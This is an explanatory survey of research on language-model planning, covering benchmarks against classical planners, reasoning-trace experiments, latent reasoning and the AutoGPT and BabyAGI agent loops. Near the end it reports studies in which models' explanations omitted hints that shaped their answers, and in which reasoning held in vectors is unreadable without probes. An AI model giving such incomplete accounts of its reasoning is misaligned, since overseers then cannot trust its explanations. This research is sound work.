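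| Floortile (robots painting a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (taking passengers up and down in an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages by truck) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
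| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where Corrêa and colleagues point out that the same pattern of actions repeats. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 181 to 156. The classical planners also have different strengths, and running all three on every task would have solved at least 253. A lead of 11 tasks is small when each model had only one attempt. The result is better read as a draw, which is still remarkable for programs not designed to plan.

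Gemini was weaker in Rovers and Sokoban. In Rovers, the best planner, LAMA, solved 34 tasks, and Gemini solved about half as many. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the goal impossible. A planner has to look ahead before choosing a move, and there is no repeating pattern it can follow.

In its Blocksworld traces, Gemini often followed the fixed rule of putting every block on the table first. The prompt didn't include this rule this time, but the model could have learned it in training. Its 34 solutions are therefore better evidence that it can track hundreds of blocks than that it can search. Several plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem.

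The models need far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips to run. Corrêa and colleagues see more promise in combining the two, and have also had language models write the rules of thumb that guide a planner's search.

### When the names disappear

Early language models failed almost completely on obfuscated tasks, and GPT-4.1 still solves none. Obfuscation hurts newer models much less. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 tasks solved to 93, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 245 to 231. Gemini wrote much longer traces for the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It can apparently make up for the lack of familiar names by reasoning more in writing.

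Even with the names changed, Gemini often identified the original domain from its structure, noting in its traces, for example, that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. If recognition explained the high score, Gemini should have lost many more tasks in the domains it did not recognise. But it lost seven tasks overall in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others.

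The comparison doesn't rule out all influence of training, since all eight domains were public before these models appeared. A model could have learned how to handle elevators even if it never writes the word "Miconic". Domains invented after training ended would be a stricter test. But remembered plans cannot explain 231 correct answers to new tasks written in random strings. To produce plans that pass the check, the model has to work out which actions are possible from the stated preconditions and effects.

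### Short plans

Any valid plan counted in that study. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked how close a model's plans come to the shortest possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems with up to hundreds of towers, in which certain blocks had to end up in one new tower. In the main tests no tower contained more than one of these goal blocks, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate:

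C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here n is the number of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every goal block except the lowest takes two more. In one of their problems, block 3 has to go onto block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

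Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of that series of problems and the shortest plan for 21%. It did find some shortest plans for more than 100 goal blocks, but these overall figures are too modest to support the claim Bohnet and colleagues make in their abstract that the model tracked the optimum "with near-perfect precision". With a limit of 60 seconds for both planners, LAMA failed or gave increasingly long plans beyond about 25 goal blocks, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved nothing. LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, where it had 30 minutes.

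These problems are also easier than they look. No two goal blocks share a tower, so clearing one never interferes with clearing another, and uncovering the goal blocks and then stacking them in order gives the shortest plan. A general planner has no built-in knowledge that the problem splits up this way. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini still found valid plans about 58% of the time, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest ones. Neither series contains the overlapping deadlocks that make shortest plans hard to find in general.

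The traces grew by about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the type of problem, as one would expect if the model worked through the plan one move at a time. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as puzzles about nodes and links, without mentioning blocks or towers. Gemini solved some very large versions of these too, though it began to fail on smaller ones. It seems to have found the method again without the familiar words.

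### Wandering

Long traces may still be badly organised. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, set out what a systematic search would require. Each step must be possible under the rules, the search must reach a goal, and every state it visits must help to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They then looked for violations in the traces of six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sorted the faults into three groups:

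- **Invalid exploration:** the model breaks the rules, skips part of the search or goes back to the wrong point.
- **Unnecessary exploration:** it tries something again that has already failed, or gets stuck in a loop.
- **Evaluation errors:** it works from an outdated state, miscalculates, or gives an answer that does not match its own trace.

In one case, models had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which equals 19, before it found 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Another model alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times and ran out of tokens. A classical search program would avoid this repetition because it keeps a list of the states it has visited. A language model's trace contains the same information, but the model has to find it there.

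Lu and colleagues also explain why a careless searcher can look competent on small problems. Imagine a tree in which every decision has two branches, with m solutions at depth d. At each decision the searcher keeps both branches in view with probability q and otherwise forgets one of them. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the chance is over 99.9% at depth 10, but it drops to about 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. The searcher has the same fault at every depth, but a test with only shallow problems would not reveal it.

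Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, and all six listed a smaller share as the number of orderings grew. This task is unusually demanding because any omission counts against the model, whereas a planner needs only one good plan. A search can also waste effort and still count as planning, so the faults are evidence that these models searched badly, not that they didn't search.

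### Counting in corridors

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning models on Sokoban puzzles that require almost no search. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to walk forwards and push the box, so the correct answer is the same move repeated the right number of times. The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares, and the models tested are DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

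All three models became unreliable when a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. An answer with one move too many or too few earned nothing. Monti and colleagues think the main problem is counting. The corridor appears in the prompt as a row of identical characters, and a small chance of losing count at each one adds up over a long row. On long corridors the models also got stuck repeating the same move or thought until they reached the token limit.

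A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner found the moves. This should have fixed the failures if the model's weakness were planning, but results improved only modestly. The planner usually ran without errors but returned a plan that was too short, apparently because the model had described the corridor incorrectly. Vertical corridors, which are spread over many lines of text, were harder than horizontal ones.

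So the limit of 25 to 30 moves applies to a particular way of presenting a problem. In Corrêa and colleagues' PDDL tasks, every object has its own name, and stronger models wrote correct plans several times as long. The corridor results still matter for anyone using a model on a map or a diagram, where a plan can fail because the model misread the starting state.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known criticism of reasoning models is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest versions. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which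 the reasoning models failed, the models wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The Tower of Hanoi attracted most of the attention. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. Providing the solution procedure in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

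*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that the test measured how long a list the models could write out rather than how well they could reason. Each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 discs at most. Models sometimes write that they will stop listing moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote correct ones for 15 discs in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials.

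However, output length cannot explain the original result. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models stop early by choice. But stopping early would only leave moves out, and the models also made illegal moves early on. With 8 discs, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with 10 discs, within the first 100 of 1,023.

Unlucky random choices also don't explain the failures. When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most probable token, it solved none of the 8-disc puzzles, compared with 18% under normal settings. Small errors in the network's own predictions may still add up over many moves.

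Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation more directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position where the last one ended. The model still began to fail at around 8 discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as 4. The copies rarely broke the rules but moved discs back and forth without making progress.

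Lawsen's program and the collapse Apple reported are compatible because they concern different parts of the job. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and a model that writes it as a program has shown that it has learned the method. A computer then keeps track of the discs. When the model has to list the moves, it must track the discs itself, and it fails at this whether or not it is given the procedure. Neither version requires much planning, since a fixed rule determines every move and there are no alternatives to compare. A later system completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves by splitting it into single steps.

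River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, is a better test of search. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out a serious mistake in Apple's first version. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but models were still marked as failing it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases but kept their conclusion, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

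Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on the solvable cases. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that it reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, which needs up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat. The larger boat allows a simple routine that works for any number of pairs. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, most crossings lead to a forbidden combination, and the model has to look ahead to find one that does not.

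### Model date, task size and scoring

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the models they used. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 problems from past planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 68% of a set with far larger tasks, against 65% for the best planner. Apple's study and the study of wandering used the same generation of models as Goebel and Zips did, so their failure points are out of date. Developers have released stronger models since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

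Step counts are a poor measure of difficulty across studies. The same generation of models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Token limits also differ. *SokoBench* allowed half as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro had in the planning tasks, which matters for models that tend to get stuck in loops.

The scoring rule can change the conclusion even about a single model, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro when only the shortest plans counted. Corrêa and colleagues expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage when the user needs a plan that is guaranteed to be the shortest.

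Models from early 2025 to early 2026 consistently do best when they can solve a problem by carrying out a routine accurately, as in Spanner or the crossing with a boat for four, and they do worse when most reasonable-looking actions lead to a dead end, as in Sokoban or the crossing with five pairs and a boat for three. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and 14 after the names were removed. No routine for Sokoban would have produced those plans.

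## Whether the written steps do the planning

A model's plan may not come from the steps it writes out, even if they show it considering and rejecting moves before choosing a plan. Suppose a model writes out a search for the Sussman anomaly and then gives the right three moves. The search might include illegal moves, in which case it isn't valid reasoning. It might be valid but have no effect, because the model would have given the same plan without it. Or the plan might depend both on the written search and on something the search leaves out, so that a reader who took the search as a full account of how the model reached its plan would be misled.

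These faults don't all matter equally for planning. A trace can do the planning even if people can't read it, but only if the answer depends on it and its steps are right often enough to reach the goal.

### Mazes with a checkable trace

The traces of a model like R1 run for pages in ordinary language, which makes them very hard to check step by step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small networks to write traces in a formal notation. The networks had to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid with walls, and their training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

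A* keeps a list of squares it has found but not yet explored. It scores each square by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps still needed, which in these mazes is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It explores the square with the lowest total next, adds that square's neighbours to the list, and continues until it reaches the goal. The path it finds is always a shortest one. A trace might begin like this, if the other two neighbours of the starting square are walls:

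```
Start: (1, 3)    Goal: (2, 5)

close  1 3 c0 c3    Explore the start: 0 steps taken, at least 3 to go.
create 1 4 c1 c2    Add a neighbour: 1 step taken, at least 2 to go.
create 0 3 c1 c4    Add another: 1 step taken, at least 4 to go.
close  1 4 c1 c2    Explore this one next, since 1 + 2 is less than 1 + 4.
```

The networks had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and path. A checker replayed every trace the networks wrote for new mazes and rejected any that entered a wall, explored a square that wasn't on the list, or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

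One network was trained on mazes without loops. On new mazes of that kind, it found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those correct answers had a valid trace. A second network, trained and tested on grids with randomly scattered walls, found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those answers had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues take any share below 100% as a sign that valid traces and correct answers are only loosely connected. This standard is harsh because a trace can have hundreds of lines, and one bad line makes it invalid even if the search still reaches the goal.

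Longer problems give better evidence. Another network, trained on mazes whose traces had at most 3,500 tokens, solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only about half of its correct answers had valid traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new training set that paired each maze and its correct path with the A* trace of another maze. The table shows how often the trained networks found a correct path on several kinds of maze.

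| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes without loops | Mazes with long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

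The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they performed about as well as the other networks or much better. Repeating the experiment with a different shuffle and different starting weights gave similar results.

A trace about another maze can't show where the walls are in this one, so these networks must have found their paths in their activations, and the written search did none of the planning. But the irrelevant traces still helped, since the network trained without traces solved only 10%. One possible reason is that each extra token gives the network another forward pass to work on the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate instead that the extra tokens work like a helpful addition to the prompt, making a new problem look more like the training examples. As they increased the share of swapped traces, accuracy dipped and then recovered, so they suspect that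 consistency matters more than correctness.

The network trained on scattered walls and correct traces may have failed some mazes only because its output was malformed, which could explain part of the advantage of swapped traces. Across all the test sets, 31% of its traces contained malformed text, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. A real search is harder to write than text that only resembles one, which may account for the difference.

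Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes without loops. The content of the search traces did matter for this model, at least on mazes somewhat different from those it had trained on, although the researchers describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small networks. On mazes with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with no traces. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze, and swapped traces were rarely better than none.

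### Rewards and open grids

The researchers then trained the small networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct paths. For the network trained on scattered walls and correct traces, accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share hardly changed for the network trained on mazes without loops. The swapped version of that network reached 99.5% accuracy and still produced no valid traces.

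The reward did not depend on the trace, so there was no reason for validity to improve. But an invalid A* trace does not prove that a network has stopped searching. After the reinforcement learning, the most common fault in the scattered-walls network's traces was exploring a square that had never been put on the list. The same fault would appear if the network had found the square in its activations and left out the line adding it to the list. The checker tests only whether a trace follows A*, so it would reject a different search method even if that method worked.

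A network trained on mazes without loops solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, although A* needs very little work there. It often kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. This was the clearest sign that the network had not learned A*. On familiar mazes, the length of its traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with how long A* took, but on grids with scattered walls the correlation was 0.02. A long trace can therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar rather than hard.

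### How far the maze results carry

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on this work to argue that the tokens a model writes before its answer, often called its trace, may mean something to a person but need not. They argue that people should trust an answer because they have checked it, not because the trace looks sensible. They exempt tool calls, which have to make sense to another program, and they don't dispute that the tokens help the model.

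This is mainly a claim about legibility, and several of their examples support it. When DeepSeek retrained its model to write readable English, the model's answers became less accurate. In one study, seeing a trace or a summary of it made people who couldn't check the answers themselves more likely to accept wrong ones. In another, the traces that were most useful for training a smaller model were the hardest for people to follow.

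Kambhampati and colleagues make a weaker argument about "aha", a word that R1 sometimes writes before it changes course. They point out that writing it only adds one more token to the model's input. But the same is true of each token in "C is on the table", and writing that sentence can make the next step much easier. The important question is whether "aha" accompanies a real change in what the model is computing.

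The maze experiments also differ from the training of a reasoning model because the small networks imitated traces that another program had written. A model like R1 writes its own traces, and training reinforces those that lead to correct answers. Even Qwen3-8B behaved differently from the small networks, so the result on swapped traces may not hold for the strongest models. This is hard to test directly because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show the full traces of their leading models, and most of the evidence comes from models with public weights.

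### Cutting and editing traces

A simple way to test whether an answer depends on a trace is to stop the model partway and make it answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the trace, with three open models on maths, logic and science questions. They kept only traces that clearly helped, so the results do not show how often a trace is unnecessary from the start.

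Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. In Google's Gemma 4 it typically came after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The rest of the trace often contained doubts and rechecks that left the answer unchanged. But before the boundary, the models sometimes switched from one high-confidence answer to another. Traces with such switches were more than twice as long as those without.

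To test the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed the later text, where the model might have noticed the errors. The later text also had some effect on the answers, since 28% of them changed when half the numbers after the boundary were changed.

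A recheck that leaves the answer unchanged may still be genuine, since a careful check of a correct plan would do the same. Only cases where the plan was wrong can show whether a model's checks have any effect.

Another problem with editing a trace is that a model may depend on the trace's conclusion more than on its reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on questions that came with the relevant documents. Replacing the correct answer in the trace with a wrong one made 40% to 64% of previously right answers wrong, while deleting a step did so for only 5% to 16%. The models often followed the answer in the trace despite having the documents. Similarly, a model that copies the last plan in its trace depends on the trace, even if the search written before that plan had no effect on it.

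If the answer stays the same after an edit to the trace, it is also unclear whether the model used the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models could give correct answers after a corrupted trace even when the researchers removed the question and left only the trace. The larger models were especially good at this. The models must have used the trace and repaired it, but in a simple editing test they would appear to have ignored it.

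Training models to be as sensitive as possible to such edits would also be a mistake. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding a model when cuts change its answer leads to shorter traces with less useful information, and that rewarding it when inserted errors change its answer discourages self-correction. A model that can't recover from a mistake would plan badly even though it would score well on this kind of test.

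### Which sentences steer the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these problems by resampling. They went back to the start of a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and picked out the runs where the new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the answers from those runs with the answers from 100 runs that kept the original sentence. In every run, the model writes all the text itself and can still revise its work.

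In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. But the first 6 becomes 0110, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. At the thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal and got 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. It then identified the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found the error in its first approach.

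That decision greatly raised the chance of a correct answer. A test that cuts the trace at that point doesn't show this, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation it needs to answer correctly. Across all the traces, sentences that set out an approach or expressed doubt about an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations. The model can usually redo the calculations once it has chosen an approach.

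This suggests that some written steps help choose a course of action, which is part of planning and is missing from the swapped maze traces. The evidence is narrow, since the main study covered 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten maths problems. Replacing a step only once can also make it look less important than it is, because models often bring the deleted idea back later in the trace (*Thought Branches*, 2025).

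### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether a model needs its trace depends partly on what it can do without one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one that mostly tests recall and one that requires several steps of graduate-level science. At each point in a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations and asked another language model to predict it from the text alone.

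On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost immediately, when the text did not yet indicate one. On the science questions, predictions from the activations and from the text both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the two rates of improvement, which is zero when the text reveals the answer as fast as the activations do. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. For gpt-oss-120b, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

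Smaller versions of R1 needed more of the trace to answer the same recall questions. So whether a trace contributes to the answer depends on the model as well as the question, and stronger models may be able to skip steps that weaker ones have to write. Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the task. Both results could be true, since the studies used different models and measured different things.

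Small planning problems are therefore a poor test of whether the written steps do the planning. A strong model may well have the answer to the Sussman anomaly before it writes anything, in which case the written steps would not help produce it. A model is much less likely to be able to solve a Blocksworld problem with hundreds of blocks in a few forward passes. This is an inference, because these studies of large models did not use planning tasks with changing states.

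Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations ("aha") appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift between answers, so the words seem to go with real uncertainty. But the researchers could not consistently match individual words to the moment of the shift.

A trace can still be an incomplete report of how a model reached its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models. The hints affected the answers, but the models' explanations left this out. So a trace can help produce a plan even when the model's explanation for that plan is misleading.

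### Steps that are not words

If the steps are there to help the model, they don't have to be words. Normally a network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to pick a token, which then becomes part of the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which skips the token and feeds the vector back in. Because a vector can represent several options at once, the model doesn't have to commit to one, as it does when it picks a token.

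They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages. It first learned from ordinary written solutions. In each later stage, they replaced the earliest remaining written step with vectors, until none were left. Training the model on vectors from the start did not work.

One of their tests, ProsQA, is in effect a route-finding problem. The model reads statements that link made-up categories, such as "grimpus" and "rorpus", and has to work out which of two conclusions follows. The path to the right conclusion has up to six links, and there are many false branches. The other test in the table is GSM8K, the set of math word problems.

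| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut easily beat written steps on ProsQA, but the last two rows show that most of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps during training. With the right training, even GPT-2 could do this search in its activations without intermediate steps. Coconut's vectors clearly helped on GSM8K, although written steps still did better.

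The vectors also seem to hold several options at once. When Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after one vector and made it continue in words, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a branch called "lempus". After two vectors, it strongly favoured "rorpus", on a different branch. If the model had written down its most probable option after the first vector, it would have been committed to the wrong path.

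Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that vectors can support a proper search of this kind. Their problem is to find which of two nodes in a directed graph can be reached from a starting node. They constructed a two-layer transformer whose vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes that can be reached in at most c steps, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the vector for node v. At each step, attention picks out every connection that starts at a node in the set and adds the node it leads to. Another part of the network then removes noise and gives all the nodes equal weight. This is breadth-first search, which follows every branch at once. The number of steps needed is at most the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected nodes. The best known method for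 written steps takes about n² of them for n nodes, but nobody has proved that written steps can't do better.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a version of ProsQA, and it was almost always right when it reasoned in vectors. With written steps, the same network solved about 75% of the problems and a twelve-layer network solved 83%. The vectors resembled the ones in the proof. Although the training examples showed only the correct route, the vectors were closest to all the nodes the search had just reached, especially those on the correct route.

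This network follows the connections, keeps the alternatives and checks which goal it has reached, so it does most of what planning requires without writing anything. A person would need a probe to see this. However, researchers have tested these methods mainly on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, studies models with at most 4 billion parameters. Related methods avoid retraining the whole model. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes one that feeds a mixture of word vectors, weighted by the words' probabilities, back into the model, which also preserves alternatives.

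Zhu and colleagues' proof shows how a network can tell whether a goal can be reached, but a plan also has to list the moves. The network would need a further procedure to trace the route back through its earlier vectors. The proof also gives each node its own direction, so the vector has to grow with the number of nodes. In Blocksworld the nodes would be arrangements of blocks, which quickly become too numerous for this as blocks are added. A network would need a more compact way to represent them or would have to search only some of them.

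## Task decomposition in AutoGPT and later agents

A model that reasons in a trace has to fit the whole problem into one answer. Developers can instead use a scaffold to give the model one piece of the problem at a time. Two small programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made this idea famous in the spring of 2023. They had a model split a goal into tasks and then work through them with little or no further instruction.

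### AutoGPT's loop

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company called Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT in March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, reports that 44,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within seven days. The project's own description, in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, promised that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Its loop is short:

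```
memory = empty
repeat:
    prompt = goal + rules + list of commands + memory + recent messages
    reply  = model(prompt)
             (thoughts, reasoning, plan, criticism, one command)
    if the command is "task complete": stop
    result = run the command
    memory = memory + reply + result
```

AutoGPT's commands included searching the web, reading and writing files, running code, and starting another copy of a model as a helper. After each action, the user could approve the next command, approve several in advance, or type feedback, according to the instructions in *Auto GPT*. Grootendorst explains in *Decoding Auto-GPT* that the reply format follows a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes reasoning before each action.

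In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer ran the prompt by hand with GPT-4, with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. GPT-4 wrote a seven-item plan, from researching what flowers mean to tweeting the finished story, and issued one command, a web search. On the next turn it rewrote the plan without the first item and started a helper called Idea Generator. The command had no place for the search results, so the developer had to add one for the helper to receive them. Later, to pick the best of eight story ideas, GPT-4 wrote a program just to find the highest rating in a list. The developer concluded that the helpers made no decision GPT-4 could not have made itself, and removing them cut the number of calls roughly in half.

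Only the command in the reply does anything outside the model. The scaffold copies the seven-item plan into the next prompt, and no other part of the program uses it. The loop requires one plan and one command per turn, but no comparison of alternatives and no prediction of what the command would change. The "criticism" field comes closest to a check, but in the flower example it mostly held general advice, such as to avoid clichés. GPT-4 may have made more predictions and comparisons than this in its activations or in the "reasoning" field, but the loop does not require them.

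The loop does let the model change course when a search finds nothing or a program crashes, because the model sees the result of each command before it chooses the next one.

AutoGPT's memory was a weak point because it recorded what the model wrote and what each command returned, but not the current state of the task. According to sudoapps in *technical dive into autogpt*, the program inserted into the prompt past events that seemed relevant and as much of the earlier conversation as would fit. The model had to work out the current state from this text on every turn.

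### BabyAGI's task list

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI at about the same time. The program has only 105 lines of code, and its original documentation survives in papiguy's copy of *babyagi*. It keeps a list of tasks and repeats four steps:

1. Take the first task from the list and have the model carry it out.
2. Store the result in a database.
3. Give the model the objective, the latest result and the current list, and ask it for new tasks.
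4. Ask the model to put the list in order.

AutoGPT's plan is only text, whereas BabyAGI takes its next task from its list. Creating and ordering tasks are parts of planning, but none of the four steps predicts what a task would change or tests whether two tasks are compatible. The program also doesn't test whether the objective has been reached, and the original version keeps running. A later version stops when the list is empty or after a set number of rounds. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the documentation for that version, notes that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results when it tries to carry them out.

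### Three blocks as a task list

Suppose someone gives BabyAGI the Sussman anomaly, in which block C starts on block A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The obvious task list restates the two parts of the goal.

```
Task 1: put A on B.     C to the table, A onto B.
Task 2: put B on C.     A to the table, B onto C.
No tasks left.          B is on C, but A is on the table.
```

Both tasks succeed and the goal is still not reached, because the second task undid the first. Reversing the two tasks does not help.

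Whether the system recovers depends on what the model happened to write in the result of the second task, because the program itself keeps no record of the blocks. If the model wrote that A had to be moved, it may add "put A on B" to the list again and finish the tower in five moves instead of three. If it wrote only that B is now on C, nothing in the result indicates that another task is needed.

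A list of three tasks would work at once: move C to the table, put B onto C, then put A onto B. But writing that list requires solving the problem first. In general, to split a job well, you have to know which subtasks it needs, in what order, and what each one must leave undisturbed, which is most of the plan. So when a system succeeds by working through subtasks, it matters a great deal who chose them.

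AutoGPT has a somewhat better chance here, because its history contains every move. It would do better still with a robot that reported the full arrangement of blocks after each move. Any mistake with the blocks can also be reversed. An agent that sends an email to the wrong person, or pushes a Sokoban box into a corner, cannot recover by revising its plan.

### Shopping and housework

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested the loop in two simulated environments. WebShop is a copy of an online shop with more than a million real products, where a purchase succeeds only if the product, its options and its price all match the request. ALFWorld is a text game about household jobs such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. The tests used 50 shopping requests and 134 games, and compared the language models with smaller programs trained to imitate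 demonstrations of each task.

| System | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
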